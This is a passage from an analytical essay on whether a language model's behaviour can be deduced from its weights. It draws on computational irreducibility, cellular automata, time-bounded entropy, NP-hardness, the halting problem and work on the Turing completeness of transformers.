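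The full set of checks took 67 seconds, but they apply only to the altered circuit and the listed prompts. Somani reports a prompt outside the list for which the proof fails. For a similar task with brackets, a circuit taken from the model exactly matched the required answers only when he kept all 144 attention heads. The proofs use exact fractions, so applying them to a running program also requires checking that rounding does not change the answers.

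Other methods have similar limits. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) demonstrates a method for proving facts about attention across up to four layers of an artificial transformer. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), work on proving accuracy from an explanation and on finding circuits with guaranteed behaviour is still confined to small models.

The failure to scale these proofs does not show that the weights of large models only partly determine their behaviour. A reasoner with unlimited time and memory could still check every input, although Llama-3.1-8B has about 10¹⁰² possible prompts of 20 tokens alone.

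The small proofs also don't show that people will be able to derive what large models do. Their tasks have exact definitions, such as "the largest number" or "the sum modulo 113", but telling a coherent story or giving sound advice has no comparable definition. Even if one existed, the shortest proof that a model meets it might be almost as long as a proof that runs the model on every prompt.

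## Outcomes that are fixed but costly to compute

Anyone with a complete description of a deterministic system can find out what it will do by running it, and sometimes by a much quicker method. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its result with substantially less work than running it. Bedau and other philosophers have built accounts of emergence on this idea, and Havlík extends Bedau's account to language models.

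### A shortcut for one rule and none for another

Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata simpler than the Game of Life. The cells form a single row, and each is white (0) or black (1). A rule sets the colour of each cell in the next row from the colours of the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule must give a result for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbers them from 0 to 255.

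Under rule 90, a new cell is black if exactly one of the two neighbours overhead is black, and the cell directly overhead makes no difference. Under rule 30, a new cell is black in two cases: if only the left of the three cells is black, or if the left one is white and at least one of the others is black. Starting from a single black cell, the two rules give these rows:

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
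|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |
| 5 | 10100000101 | 11011110111 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut. One step makes each cell the exclusive-or of the cells one place to its left and right. Over two steps, the original cell in the middle counts twice and cancels out, which leaves the exclusive-or of the cells two places away. In the same way, if n is any power of two, n steps make each cell the exclusive-or of the cells n places to its left and right. For example, if the pattern starts from a single black cell, the only black cells at step 4 are four places from the centre. Since 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, six jumps can replace 1,000 steps.

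No comparable shortcut is known for rule 30. Working out step 1,000 from a single black cell means filling in about a million cells.

*Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) describes Wolfram's four classes of rules. The first class settles into a uniform state, the second settles into a repeating pattern, the third produces apparent randomness, and the fourth produces a mixture of randomness and order. The paper gives rule 90 as an example of the third class, and rule 90 has shortcuts, so Wolfram's claim that the third and fourth classes have none can't be true of the whole third class. The six jumps work even when rule 90 turns a disordered first row into rows that look random.

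Wolfram also claims that no observer can predict an irreducible system without using "as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". Tabatabaei Ghomi, who quotes the passage, objects that Wolfram neither proves this nor explains exactly what he means by "as many steps".

### Derivable only by simulation

Bedau's definition of weak emergence relies on the same idea. He defines it as derivability only by simulation, which means working through the interactions of a system's parts. Berenstain points out that Bedau intends the need for simulation as an objective fact about the system. Every possible derivation must be a simulation, whether or not anyone has found one.

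Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates the difference with a pendulum and a pinball machine. The position of an ideal pendulum at time t is A cos(ωt), where A is the width of the swing and ω its rate, so we can calculate it without following the earlier swings. There seems to be no such formula for the pinball, so we have to follow it from bounce to bounce.

Havlík suggests that neural networks may be like the pinball machine. Referring to their training, he finds the word "simulation" misleading and prefers "realisation", by which he means that one can infer the system's properties only by making them occur. He then makes the stronger claim that, even in principle, a detailed description of each neuron's activity provides no satisfactory way to deduce a model's ability to generalise.

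Anyone who has a picture and a trained network's weights can work out the network's answer before the network gives it, by running the same arithmetic on a faster computer. For a language model, this takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, or about 16 billion operations per token for Llama-3.1-8B. Havlík says that nobody can determine in advance whether a network will recognise the next picture of a cat, because there are no rules for checking, but the network's arithmetic provides those rules. His claim goes beyond Bedau's definition, which requires that a derivation exists, and conflicts with his own view that a trained network is deterministic.

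The word "realisation" doesn't avoid this problem, because anyone who works out every sum on paper has both derived the output and run the network. The same is true of training. Deducing that a network can recognise cats also requires knowing which pictures show cats, but that is not a missing fact about the neurons.

Havlík also appeals to physics. Philosophers still dispute whether the laws of heat follow from the mechanics of molecules, partly because the derivations depend on quantities that physicists have to get from experiments or approximations. A complete description of a network already includes every quantity needed to compute its behavior.

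The output of some networks can be predicted without running them. The small transformer that learned to add modulo 113 performs many thousands of operations to find 55 + 71, but someone who knows that it has learned the task can subtract 113 from 126 and predict that it will answer 13. Havlík presents the parallel between large language models and cellular automata as a hypothesis and does not prove that the models lack such shortcuts.

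### What irreducibility guarantees

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that even a truly irreducible process may be predictable. He considers several possible meanings of "irreducible" and asks what each would rule out.

A process can be predictable even if no formula gives its result directly. Suppose a single bacterium and all its descendants divide once per generation. One program finds the number after n generations by adding 1 for each bacterium that divides, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions. Another program doubles the total n times. For ten generations, the first program needs 1,023 operations and the second needs 10. The second program could predict the result of the first even if nobody had discovered the formula 2ⁿ.

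A definition by Hervé Zwirn instead requires that no other method has a lower order of growth, which describes how quickly the work increases with the length of the run. But methods with the same order of growth can differ greatly in speed. If one method takes 100n operations for a run of n steps and another takes n, the work grows in proportion to n for both, but the second reaches the same result with a hundredth of the work.

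Irreducibility could also mean that exact prediction is NP-hard, that is, at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a fast method that solves such problems exactly in all cases. One example is finding the shortest route through a list of towns. Good approximate routes are often easy to find, though, and an approximate prediction may be enough. Finally, if irreducibility means that no single algorithm can predict every case, some algorithms may still predict many cases.

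Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility rules out prediction only if it must cover every case, extend over unlimited time or be perfectly precise. Real predictions vary in quality, which he measures with the Brier score, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. In his example, it rains on all ten days, and two forecasters each predict rain on six days and sun on four. The one who is always 60 percent confident scores 0.48, and the one who is always 90 percent confident scores 0.66. The overconfident forecaster does worse than someone who gives rain a 50 percent chance every day, which amounts to making no prediction and scores 0.5.

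This leaves accounts like Bedau's with a dilemma. If only perfect prediction counts, every natural system is unpredictable, so calling one emergent doesn't distinguish it from the others. If good approximate prediction is enough, an irreducible system may still be predictable. Bedau has suggested that emergence comes in degrees, and Paul Hovda tried to measure it by the amount of simulation a derivation needs. But Hovda admits that this amount depends on the language used to describe the system and on what counts as a step.

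The first half of the dilemma is weaker for computer programs than for the weather, because anyone who copies a program's complete state can predict its output exactly by running the copy. Exact prediction is therefore a reasonable standard for networks, though it takes far less work for some than for others. If large models turned out to be irreducible, they would really differ from the network that adds modulo 113 in how much work prediction takes, but a reasoner with unlimited time could still predict either one exactly.

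### Patterns with short descriptions

Berenstain defends the view that weak emergence is more than a fact about what we can know, but she thinks Bedau's definition is too broad. A cellular automaton may pass from one random state to another, and simulation may be the only way to derive the later state. Bedau's definition counts that state as weakly emergent even though it has no structure that anyone would want to explain.

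She therefore requires that a weakly emergent state also be algorithmically compressible, meaning it has a description shorter than a cell-by-cell list. Her example is a grid of 144 cells, 28 of them black. Listing every cell takes 144 bits, and she says that identifying just the black cells takes 29. That figure is too low, because pointing to one cell among 144 takes about 7 bits. But she is right that the grid is compressible, because we could number all the grids with 28 black cells and give this one's number, which takes about 99 bits.

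Berenstain's argument against Wilson concerns limits that apply to every possible observer. Georg Cantor proved that nobody can pair off the whole numbers with the real numbers. We take this to be a fact about numbers and don't expect a cleverer person to do it. Berenstain thinks we should treat the limits on deriving weakly emergent states in the same way, since they follow from facts about computation.

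The comparison fails without a proof like Cantor's, and nobody has proved that simulation is the only way to predict rule 30 or a language model. Even with such a proof, the result would be a kind of weak emergence, since Berenstain intends her account to be compatible with materialism and the states can still be derived by simulation.

The new condition also excludes less than she hopes. She measures compressibility by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints the pattern. Row 1,000 of rule 30 has 2,001 cells and looks disordered, but a very short program can print it by starting with one black cell and applying the rule 1,000 times. Any system with simple rules and a simple start has compressible states for a very long time, however random they look. To separate patterns from apparent randomness in such a system, a measure must also include how long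 the short program runs.

### A short seed and a million bits

Cryptographers have such a measure. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) gives the usual definition of a secure pseudorandom generator: it expands a short seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from truly random bits with more than a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. Equivalently, no efficient method can predict the next bit noticeably better than guessing.

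Suppose someone chooses a 256-bit seed at random and uses a generator to expand it into a million bits. Each seed leads to only one output, so the output has at most 256 bits of entropy. For an observer who knows the seed and the generator, it has none. An observer with unlimited time who sees the output but not the seed could try the 2²⁵⁶ possible seeds, about 10⁷⁷, until one reproduced the output. A computer that tried a billion billion seeds per second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all.

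Finzi and colleagues define an entropy for observers with limited time. From the programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit, they choose the one that minimizes the program's length plus the average number of bits needed to specify the data with its help. The length of this program, which they call epiplexity, measures the structure that the observer can learn. The average number of bits, which they call time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random.

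They prove that the output of a secure generator has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy for an efficient observer and almost no epiplexity. In the example, the observers differ as follows:

| What the observer has | Bits missing about the output |
|---|---|
| The generator, the seed and time to run it | 0 |
| The generator and unlimited time, but no seed | At most 256 |
| The generator and limited time, but no seed | Nearly 1,000,000 |

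Shannon information doesn't have to be lost here. The seed X determines the output Y, so H(Y|X) is 0. If no two seeds give the same output, the output also determines the seed, so H(X|Y) is 0 too, even though nobody could find the seed in practice.

Nobody has proved that secure generators exist. They exist only if one-way functions do, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers assume these functions exist, and programmers use similar methods every day. According to Finzi and colleagues, the machine-learning library JAX produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

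### Information that an observer can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, limit the observer in a different way. They choose a family 𝒱 of prediction methods that the observer may use. The remaining uncertainty about Y given X, written H_𝒱(Y|X), is the average number of bits by which the best method in the family falls short of certainty. The usable information that X provides about Y is

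I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y|X),

where H_𝒱(Y) is the uncertainty of an observer who has to predict without X. If the family contains every possible method, this is the ordinary Shannon information.

The exclusive-or network shows how calculation can increase usable information. Suppose an observer may only multiply each available number by a weight, add the results and turn the total into a probability. Given the two inputs, which are independent fair bits, no choice of weights does better than a 50 percent guess at the exclusive-or. The inputs therefore give this observer 0 bits of usable information about the answer, even though they determine it.

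If the same observer is given the values of the two middle neurons, the answer equals the first value minus twice the second. The observer can then predict the answer with as close to full certainty as desired, so the usable information is 1 bit. The middle layer makes this bit usable even though it loses half a bit of Shannon information about the inputs.

Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. An observer with unlimited computing power can decrypt it, so for that observer it contains as much information as the original text. To an ordinary reader it is useless until somebody decrypts it. Xu and colleagues conclude that computation can "create usable information", and that the data processing inequality, which rules out such gains in Shannon information, does not hold for usable information.

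*Data Checklist* (2024) points out that extracting a feature from data does not violate the data processing inequality, because it adds no information and only makes existing information easier to use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the same distinction to the states inside a network, which may contain a lot of information about a quantity in a form that a simple predictor cannot use.

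### Rule 30 for a language model

Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict cellular automata, to test how the automata look to an observer with limited computing power. They gave the models random rows of 64 cells and asked for the row after 48 steps. For rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the models soon made nearly perfect predictions. For rule 54, which mixes order and disorder, they kept improving with more training computation. For rule 30, they made no progress.

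The models in this experiment lacked information about the outcome. The starting row and the rule leave no uncertainty about the final row, so H(Y|X) is 0, but the time-bounded version of this entropy can be large. Inaccessible information is therefore closer to what step 5 of the argument requires than the loss of a prompt or a training history, which leaves somebody uncertain only about the past.

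But the models' failure is weak evidence that the task is hard. Finzi and colleagues call the results of rule 30 intractable to predict with limited computation, although an ordinary program can find the final row in 3,072 simple operations, by updating 64 cells 48 times. Their method estimates time-bounded entropy with neural networks, so it can overestimate the entropy if the networks miss a pattern that a short program would capture.

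A second experiment used only 8 steps of rule 30. The models learned to predict the later row from the earlier one as well as is theoretically possible, but they didn't reach the theoretical limit when predicting the earlier row from the later one. Researchers believe rule 30 is hard to reverse, though nobody has proved it.

### Hard questions about known weights

Many questions about a network take far more computation to answer than a single forward pass. One pass is enough to compute the network's output for a given input, but deciding whether any input leads to a certain output may require trying a vast number of inputs.

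For example, suppose a puzzle has yes-or-no unknowns that must satisfy a list of conditions, such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron max(0, c − a − b) equals 1 if a proposed solution breaks this condition and 0 if it does not. A network with one such neuron per condition, and an output that adds up their values, counts the broken conditions. Its weights are all 1, 0 or −1, and anyone can read them off the list.

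The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input of zeros and ones makes this network output 0. With 300 unknowns, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible inputs, too many to try one by one. Computer scientists have proved that a fast method for this puzzle, called satisfiability, would provide a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most of them doubt that such a method exists. So even when all the weights are known, there is probably no fast method that can determine whether any given network of neurons like max(0, x) ever produces a forbidden output.

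Finding the part of a network responsible for its behaviour can be equally hard. One can add to the puzzle network a final neuron that passes on 1 if no condition is broken and 0 otherwise. If the puzzle has no solution, this neuron always passes on 0, so removing its connection to the output doesn't change what the network does, but if there is a solution, the connection is necessary. A method that always found the smallest circuit matching a network on every input would therefore also show whether such a puzzle has a solution.

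Researchers usually require only that a circuit perform well on a sample of inputs. This makes each candidate easy to test, but a network with 100 connections has about 10³⁰ subsets of connections. According to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), researchers use approximate methods, and the circuit they find may depend heavily on how they measure performance and how much error they allow. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that avoids trying the subsets one by one. Doubling the number of places the method examines in the model roughly quadruples the computation.

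These difficulties concern the hardest cases, and Tabatabaei Ghomi's warning applies to them too. Many satisfiability puzzles are easy, and so are many questions about particular networks. But under the usual assumptions of cryptography, some properties of fully known weights cannot be found efficiently. Given unlimited time, one could still answer any question about what a network does with a finite set of inputs by trying them all, whereas some questions about programs that may run forever are undecidable.

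### Whether inaccessible information is lost

Information can reasonably be called lost if nobody can ever recover it. Once the only copy of the 256-bit seed is gone, the rest of the million bits is as unpredictable to any real observer as coin tosses. We already say that a computer loses a bit when it erases one, even if a reasoner without limits could work it out from the surroundings. If we say so because the bit can't be recovered in practice, the same test should apply to the seed. The measures from Xu et al. and Finzi et al. can then express how much information is missing for an observer with given resources.

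The argument against calling this information loss is that the information can become accessible again without any new data. If a mathematician found a fast way to break the generator, they could recover the seed from the same million bits. It would be odd to say that the discovery had restored a lost seed. With the exclusive-or network, however, no advance in mathematics could show which of two possible inputs had produced an output of 1.

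Which usage is better depends on the question. Someone who wants to protect a secret or forecast a model's behaviour has limited time, so inaccessible information is effectively lost to them. But Step 5 of the argument requires a loss that could defeat even a reasoner with unlimited time and memory, and information that would merely take too much computation to extract is not lost in that sense.

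## Outcomes that no general procedure can decide

With enough time, anyone can find out what a program does in its first million steps by running it. But running it can't always show everything it will ever do, because it may never stop. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm does this correctly in every case.

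### Turing's proof

It is easy to tell whether some programs will stop. A program that prints one line stops, and one that prints the same line forever does not. It is harder to tell for a program that Murialdo and colleagues describe, which tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops if it finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes. It stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The conjecture dates from 1742, and mathematicians have confirmed it for every even number from 4 to 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved it.

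The proof starts by assuming that somebody has solved the halting problem. Suppose a program H takes the text of any program and any input, and always reports correctly whether that program stops on that input. One could then write a program D, which takes the text of a program P and follows these steps:

1. Use H to find out whether P stops when its input is its own text.
2. If H reports that P stops, loop forever.
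3. If H reports that P runs forever, stop.

D can take its own text as input. If D then stops, H must have reported that it runs forever, and if D runs forever, H must have reported that it stops. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

The difficulty lies entirely with programs that never stop. If a program does stop, running it for long enough will show this, but a program that has not stopped after a billion years may still stop later.

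Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial question about how a program's outputs depend on its inputs, which also rules out deciding whether a program always squares the number it receives (Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues, *More Really is Different*, 2008).

### An argument for strong emergence

Murialdo and colleagues use the halting problem to argue for strong emergence in a universe that works like a computer. They assume that the universe is a deterministic computer, or a simulation running on one, that it can perform only a finite number of steps in its lifetime, and that nothing except random information enters from outside. Their definition of strong emergence also differs from Chalmers's. He asks what a being with unlimited powers could deduce, while they ask what a computer with large but finite powers could predict. The argument has six premises:

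1. A phenomenon is strongly emergent if it belongs entirely to our universe, has physical effects, and cannot be derived from the bottom up within the universe.
2. A question and its answer belong entirely to the universe if both can be expressed there and the answer is knowable and discoverable.
3. An answer is knowable if it is objectively true and the universe allows convincing evidence for it.
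4. An answer is discoverable if the universe actually contains what is needed to produce that evidence.
5. A person or machine that learns such an answer can act on it, which gives the answer physical effects.
6. Some questions and answers belong entirely to the universe but cannot be derived within it.

It follows that the universe contains strong emergence.

Halting questions are supposed to satisfy premise 6. Whatever the universe's limit on computing steps, some programs stop only after exceeding it, and Murialdo and colleagues argue that some of these have no shortcut that fits within the limit. To show that the answers are still knowable, they rely on MIP* = RE, a theorem that Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues published in 2021. By this theorem, somebody with little time can check that a program stops by questioning several "provers" who have unlimited computing power and share entangled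 quantum particles but cannot talk to each other. The time this check takes does not depend on how long the program runs.

Murialdo and colleagues illustrate this kind of proof with a blind woman, Alice, who has two marbles that feel identical. Bob claims they differ in colour. Alice hides the marbles, swaps them a secret number of times and asks Bob which is which. If Bob were only guessing, he would have about a one in a million chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row, so 20 correct answers give Alice good evidence of a difference she could not have found herself.

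A robot could check whether a program halts and then act on the result. According to Murialdo and colleagues, three things determine the robot's behaviour: how it is built, the software and messages it receives, and the fact that the program halts, which they call "ethereal information".

The third item is redundant. The check is a short calculation, so the robot's program, the messages and any random numbers it draws already determine the result. Whether a given program stops is a mathematical fact that cannot vary between universes. Murialdo and colleagues imagine two universes in which the robot receives identical messages but behaves differently because the program stops in only one of them, yet they accept that the answer probably follows from how a universe is built.

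For some programs, the provers would also need more particles than the universe contains to produce the evidence. No algorithm can calculate in advance how large a quantum state they must share for each program, because a computer could then solve the halting problem by testing every strategy up to that size, to a good enough approximation. The required size therefore has no limit that holds for all programs.

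Murialdo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove any answers are discoverable. They imagine people who simply know which programs stop, but think it unlikely that such people exist. In their main case study, John tests whether he is a Boltzmann brain, a brain that forms by chance from drifting particles and has false memories of a world. He checks the published solution to a puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check. If the solution is correct, he has reason to think that a real world with real computers produced it. This would give John evidence about his situation, but it does not show that he could learn something that the universe has too few steps to compute.

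Even if all six premises were true, the conclusion would not establish strong emergence in Chalmers's sense. The provers can confirm only that a program stops, and every program that stops does so after a finite number of steps. A reasoner with unlimited time could therefore run the program and derive every answer the provers can confirm. The argument identifies outcomes that require more computation than a finite universe can perform, which is closer to Bedau's weak emergence.

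### Infinite magnets

Gu and colleagues make a claim about physics that does not depend on the computer being limited. They study the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of spins, each either 0 or 1, that interact only with their nearest neighbours. They consider infinite grids in which the same block of interactions repeats, so a short description specifies every interaction. They then ask about the ground state, the arrangement of spins with the lowest energy.

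Finding the lowest energy can amount to performing a computation. Suppose two neighbouring spins, s and t, contribute s + t − 2st to the energy. This is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ, so in the ground state t copies s. Larger blocks of spins can compute any other logical function this way. Gu and colleagues arrange these blocks so that each row carries out the next step of a cellular automaton. A magnetic field fixes the first row as the starting pattern, and the ground state then contains the automaton's whole history.

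Some cellular automata can run any program, and whether the program stops can affect how many cells are on in the long run. Gu and colleagues add blocks whose spins are all 1 when a particular cell is on and all 0 when it is off. Large enough blocks mostly determine the magnetisation, the proportion of spins in state 1. An algorithm that could calculate the magnetisation of every such grid would therefore solve the halting problem. Gu and colleagues conclude that even a complete theory of the smallest parts of nature might not be enough to derive every large-scale law.

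Cubitt and colleagues prove a similar result about quantum materials in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015). The spectral gap is the difference in energy between a material's ground state and its next-lowest state. No algorithm can decide, for every description of an infinite material, whether the material has a gap. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (2026) summarises the construction for a chain of particles. The construction combines a system with a gap, a system without one, and a third system whose lowest energy depends on whether a program stops. If the program never stops, this energy stays at 1 or above and the chain has a gap. If the program stops, the energy falls without limit as the chain gets longer, and the gap disappears.

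*The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (2026) describes an algorithm that produces upper bounds on a version of the gap, and these bounds approach the true value. No general algorithm produces lower bounds that do so. If the gap is known to be either 0 or at least 1, an upper bound below 1 shows that it is 0. If the bound hasn't yet fallen below 1, no general procedure can tell whether it ever will, just as none can tell whether a running program will eventually stop.

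These results apply only to infinite systems. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that most scientists consider any finite system computable, but argue that physicists need infinite systems to understand real ones. Phase transitions, such as the sudden loss of magnetism in heated iron, are an example. According to *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009), a true phase transition can occur only in an infinite system. In a large finite magnet, the magnetisation changes very steeply but continuously.

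The infinite model of iron is useful because real pieces of iron behave almost exactly as it predicts. Finite samples of the undecidable magnets may not match their infinite model. If the program encoded in a magnet stops only after 10¹⁰⁰ steps, every sample with fewer rows looks as if the program never stops. No algorithm can compute in general how large a sample must be before it resembles the infinite magnet, so we may learn nothing from the infinite result about any sample that could exist.

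### A language model with a limited window

A single forward pass always finishes, but text generation stops by itself only if the model produces an end token. One can therefore ask whether generation from a given prompt will ever stop.

Suppose the program uses greedy decoding and shows the model only the latest K tokens, from a vocabulary of V tokens. The current window determines the next token, and therefore the next window. There are V^K possible full windows, so one of them must recur within V^K steps, and from then on the text repeats forever. One can therefore decide whether the model ever stops by filling the window and then running the program for V^K steps, since a model that has not stopped by then never will.

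In a small example, the only tokens are 0 and 1, the window holds three of them, and the next token is 1 if the window contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. Starting from 100, the windows are 100, 001, 011, 110 and then 100 again. From there the same four windows repeat forever, so we know that 111 will never appear.

In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024), Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues trained a small model on a similar sequence. They prompted it with all 14 possible sequences of one, two or three tokens and recorded its probabilities for the next token, which gave them a complete table of its behaviour. They prove that any language model with a limited context window has such a table. For GPT-3, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 2,048, they count about 10⁹⁶³² possible steps from one window to the next.

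Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a window of about the same length, so the number of possible windows has about 654,000 digits. Even at a billion billion tokens per second, going through them all would take a number of years with over 653,000 digits. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) points out that ordinary language uses far fewer windows, because only a few words can sensibly follow a given text. But even with ten choices at each position, the count would have about 128,000 digits, and a model that runs for long enough may not keep to ordinary language.

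Random sampling does not change the conclusion if the program uses a pseudorandom generator, since the generator also has a finite number of states. A generator with 128 bits of memory adds about 39 digits to the count. Storing internal states from tokens that have left the window does not change the conclusion either, as long as the storage has a fixed size. The halting problem for such a system is decidable, though nobody could ever carry out the procedure.

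### A language model with unlimited memory

A model with a limited window can take part in an unlimited computation if it has somewhere to store its results. Schuurmans showed this in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023) by connecting Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, to an external memory. Without changing the weights, he used prompts to make the model simulate a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can run any program if it has enough memory.

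Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini removed most of the machinery outside the model in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024). Their program keeps one long string of symbols. At each step, the model reads the symbols at the front, the program adds the model's response to the end, and the reading position moves forward by one. If the response is a copy of the first symbol, the string rotates, so repeated copying can bring any part of it to the front for the model to read.

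They translated a universal Turing machine into 2,027 rules for this process and wrote a single prompt that made Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro follow them at temperature zero. They tested every rule. Because each step uses just one rule, these tests cover computations of any length, provided that the model always gives the same response to the same input and the string can grow without limit. A rounding difference that changed a single response could break the simulation.

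If the model always adds one token per response as the reading position moves forward by one, the part of the string still in use never gets longer. An input of n tokens then allows at most V^n different strings, where V is the vocabulary size, so the process must eventually stop or repeat. Schuurmans and colleagues sometimes have the model add two tokens, which lets the string grow without limit.

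Other proofs that transformers can run any program rely on different sources of unlimited memory. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes an earlier proof that builds on a 1992 result about recurrent networks and needs numbers with unlimited digits. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) uses a fixed number of bits for the weights, but the window must be long enough to hold the computation's memory. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) constructs a transformer that can compute any computable function given the right prompt, but notes that real models have bounded windows.

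Cui, Wei and He object in *Position* (2026) that if the window or the precision grows with the input, the proofs in this literature describe a family of models, while people use one model with fixed limits. What that model can compute depends on how the surrounding program manages its text. A program that replaces old text with a short summary allows only constant memory, while one that appends single tokens to a string allows memory proportional to the input. If the program can call a tool that runs arbitrary code, the system can compute anything computable "regardless of" the model, since the tool could do all the computation.

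Qiao, Yu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026). They consider a single model that attends to the entire text, however long, but rounds its numbers to a fixed number of digits. Such a model cannot do arithmetic on inputs of every length. The sums 1, 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on have different answers, but rounding eventually prevents the model from telling the longer ones apart. However, they can combine fixed-precision models with a memory and simple tools to construct an agent that does the same work as any given Turing machine.

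They also study models with unlimited precision. Changing one token before the last in a text of n tokens changes the output of a model with L layers by at most a constant times

(ln n)^(L−1) / n.

This shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer, so the model's confidence in answers that depend on a single early token must eventually fall. But the limit doesn't matter in practice for deep models, because with 32 layers the expression falls below 1 only when the text is longer than about 10⁶⁸ tokens.

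| What the system can store | Possible configurations | Can an algorithm always decide whether it stops? |
|---|---|---|
| A window of K tokens | At most V^K | Yes |
| A string that stays as long as its n-token input | At most V^n | Yes |
| A string or memory that can grow without limit | Infinitely many | No, if the system can run any program |

Suppose an agent has unlimited memory and can send email. No algorithm can decide, for every prompt, whether the agent will ever send an email. Such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, because a user could prompt the agent to simulate any program and send an email only if the program stops. Predicting whether the agent sends an email would then settle whether the program stops. The weights are the same for every prompt, so knowing them does not make the question decidable.

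A real agent has a finite disk, so it is in the same position as a model with a limited window. The undecidable case is an idealisation in which somebody can always add more storage.

### Truths without a proof

Undecidability concerns infinite classes of questions. For a yes-or-no question about a single program, some algorithm always gives the right answer, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is correct. The halting problem therefore does not by itself show that any particular fact is impossible to deduce. Each finite stretch of the agent's behaviour is also computable.

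For any consistent set of mathematical axioms that a computer can list and that is strong enough to describe computations, there is a particular program that runs forever without the axioms being able to prove it. Gu and colleagues credit the argument for this to the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. If the axioms could prove, for every program that runs forever, that it does so, then one could decide any halting question by running the program while searching through all possible proofs, until either the program stopped or a proof that it never stops turned up. But no algorithm can decide every halting question, so the axioms must miss at least one such program. Stronger axioms may prove this case, but they will leave others unproved.

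Likewise, for some prompt, the agent never sends an email, but nobody can prove this from the chosen axioms, even with a complete record of the weights, code and prompt. Step 3 of the argument claims that whatever the weights fix is deducible in principle. Whether the agent's case contradicts that claim depends on what it means for a reasoner to have unlimited time. A reasoner who can use any finite amount of time could follow the agent for as long as they liked without learning that it will never send an email. A reasoner who could complete infinitely many steps would see the agent's whole future and know that it never sends one.

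Neither reading makes the missing email strongly emergent in the way that Chalmers thinks consciousness is. The agent's own rules determine that it never sends the message, without any additional law of nature, but there is no finite proof that it never does.

### How little information is missing

A few bits are enough to answer many halting questions. Suppose someone wants to know which of 1,000 programs eventually stop, and knows only that k of them do. They can run all 1,000 in parallel until k have stopped, then conclude that the rest never will. Since k is between 0 and 1,000, it fits in 10 bits. For n programs, k takes about log₂ n bits, so 20 bits are enough for a million programs. This is a standard result in algorithmic information theory.

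No algorithm can compute k, the number of programs that halt, for every list of programs, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. One can run the programs and count those that have stopped, and the count will eventually reach k, but in general nobody can tell when it has. If one guesses k instead and the guess is too high, the procedure never ends. If the guess is too low, the procedure wrongly concludes that some halting programs run forever.

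These few bits are not lost information in Shannon's sense. The list of programs determines k, so the uncertainty about k given the programs is 0. No computation has erased k, and a recording of the past would not reveal it.

The halting problem is also undecidable for machines that never lose information, such as Bennett's, which record every step. Any program can be rewritten to keep such a record, and the new version halts if and only if the original does. An algorithm that decided halting for all these rewritten programs would therefore decide it for every program.

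A machine can thus preserve all its information while some truths about its future have no finite proof from the chosen axioms. Step 5 of the argument requires anyone who claims that something cannot be deduced to show that the system loses information. That requirement is mistaken for a reasoner who must finish in finite time. Step 3 also needs a restriction, because it can fail for statements about what a system with unlimited memory will never do. It holds for everything a network does in a finite time, and for the entire future of a deterministic system with a fixed amount of memory.

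## Information discarded by higher-level descriptions

Scientists rarely describe a system in complete detail. An engineer describes the air in a room by its temperature and pressure, not by the speed of every molecule, and a researcher may describe a trained network by the rule it has learned instead of its weights. Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description with a shorter one that treats many detailed states as the same. The shorter description contains less information, but some researchers argue that it can reveal causes that are missing from the full description.

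### When a short description predicts its own future

Suppose a counter runs from 0 to 5 and then returns to 0. One description records only whether the number is even or odd. The two alternate, so anyone who knows which it is now can predict it at every later step without knowing the number itself. Another description records only whether the number is low (0, 1 or 2) or high (3, 4 or 5). The next number is low after 0 or 1 but high after 2. Someone who knows only that the number is low, and considers the three possibilities equally likely, lacks 0.918 bits of information about whether the next one will be low or high.

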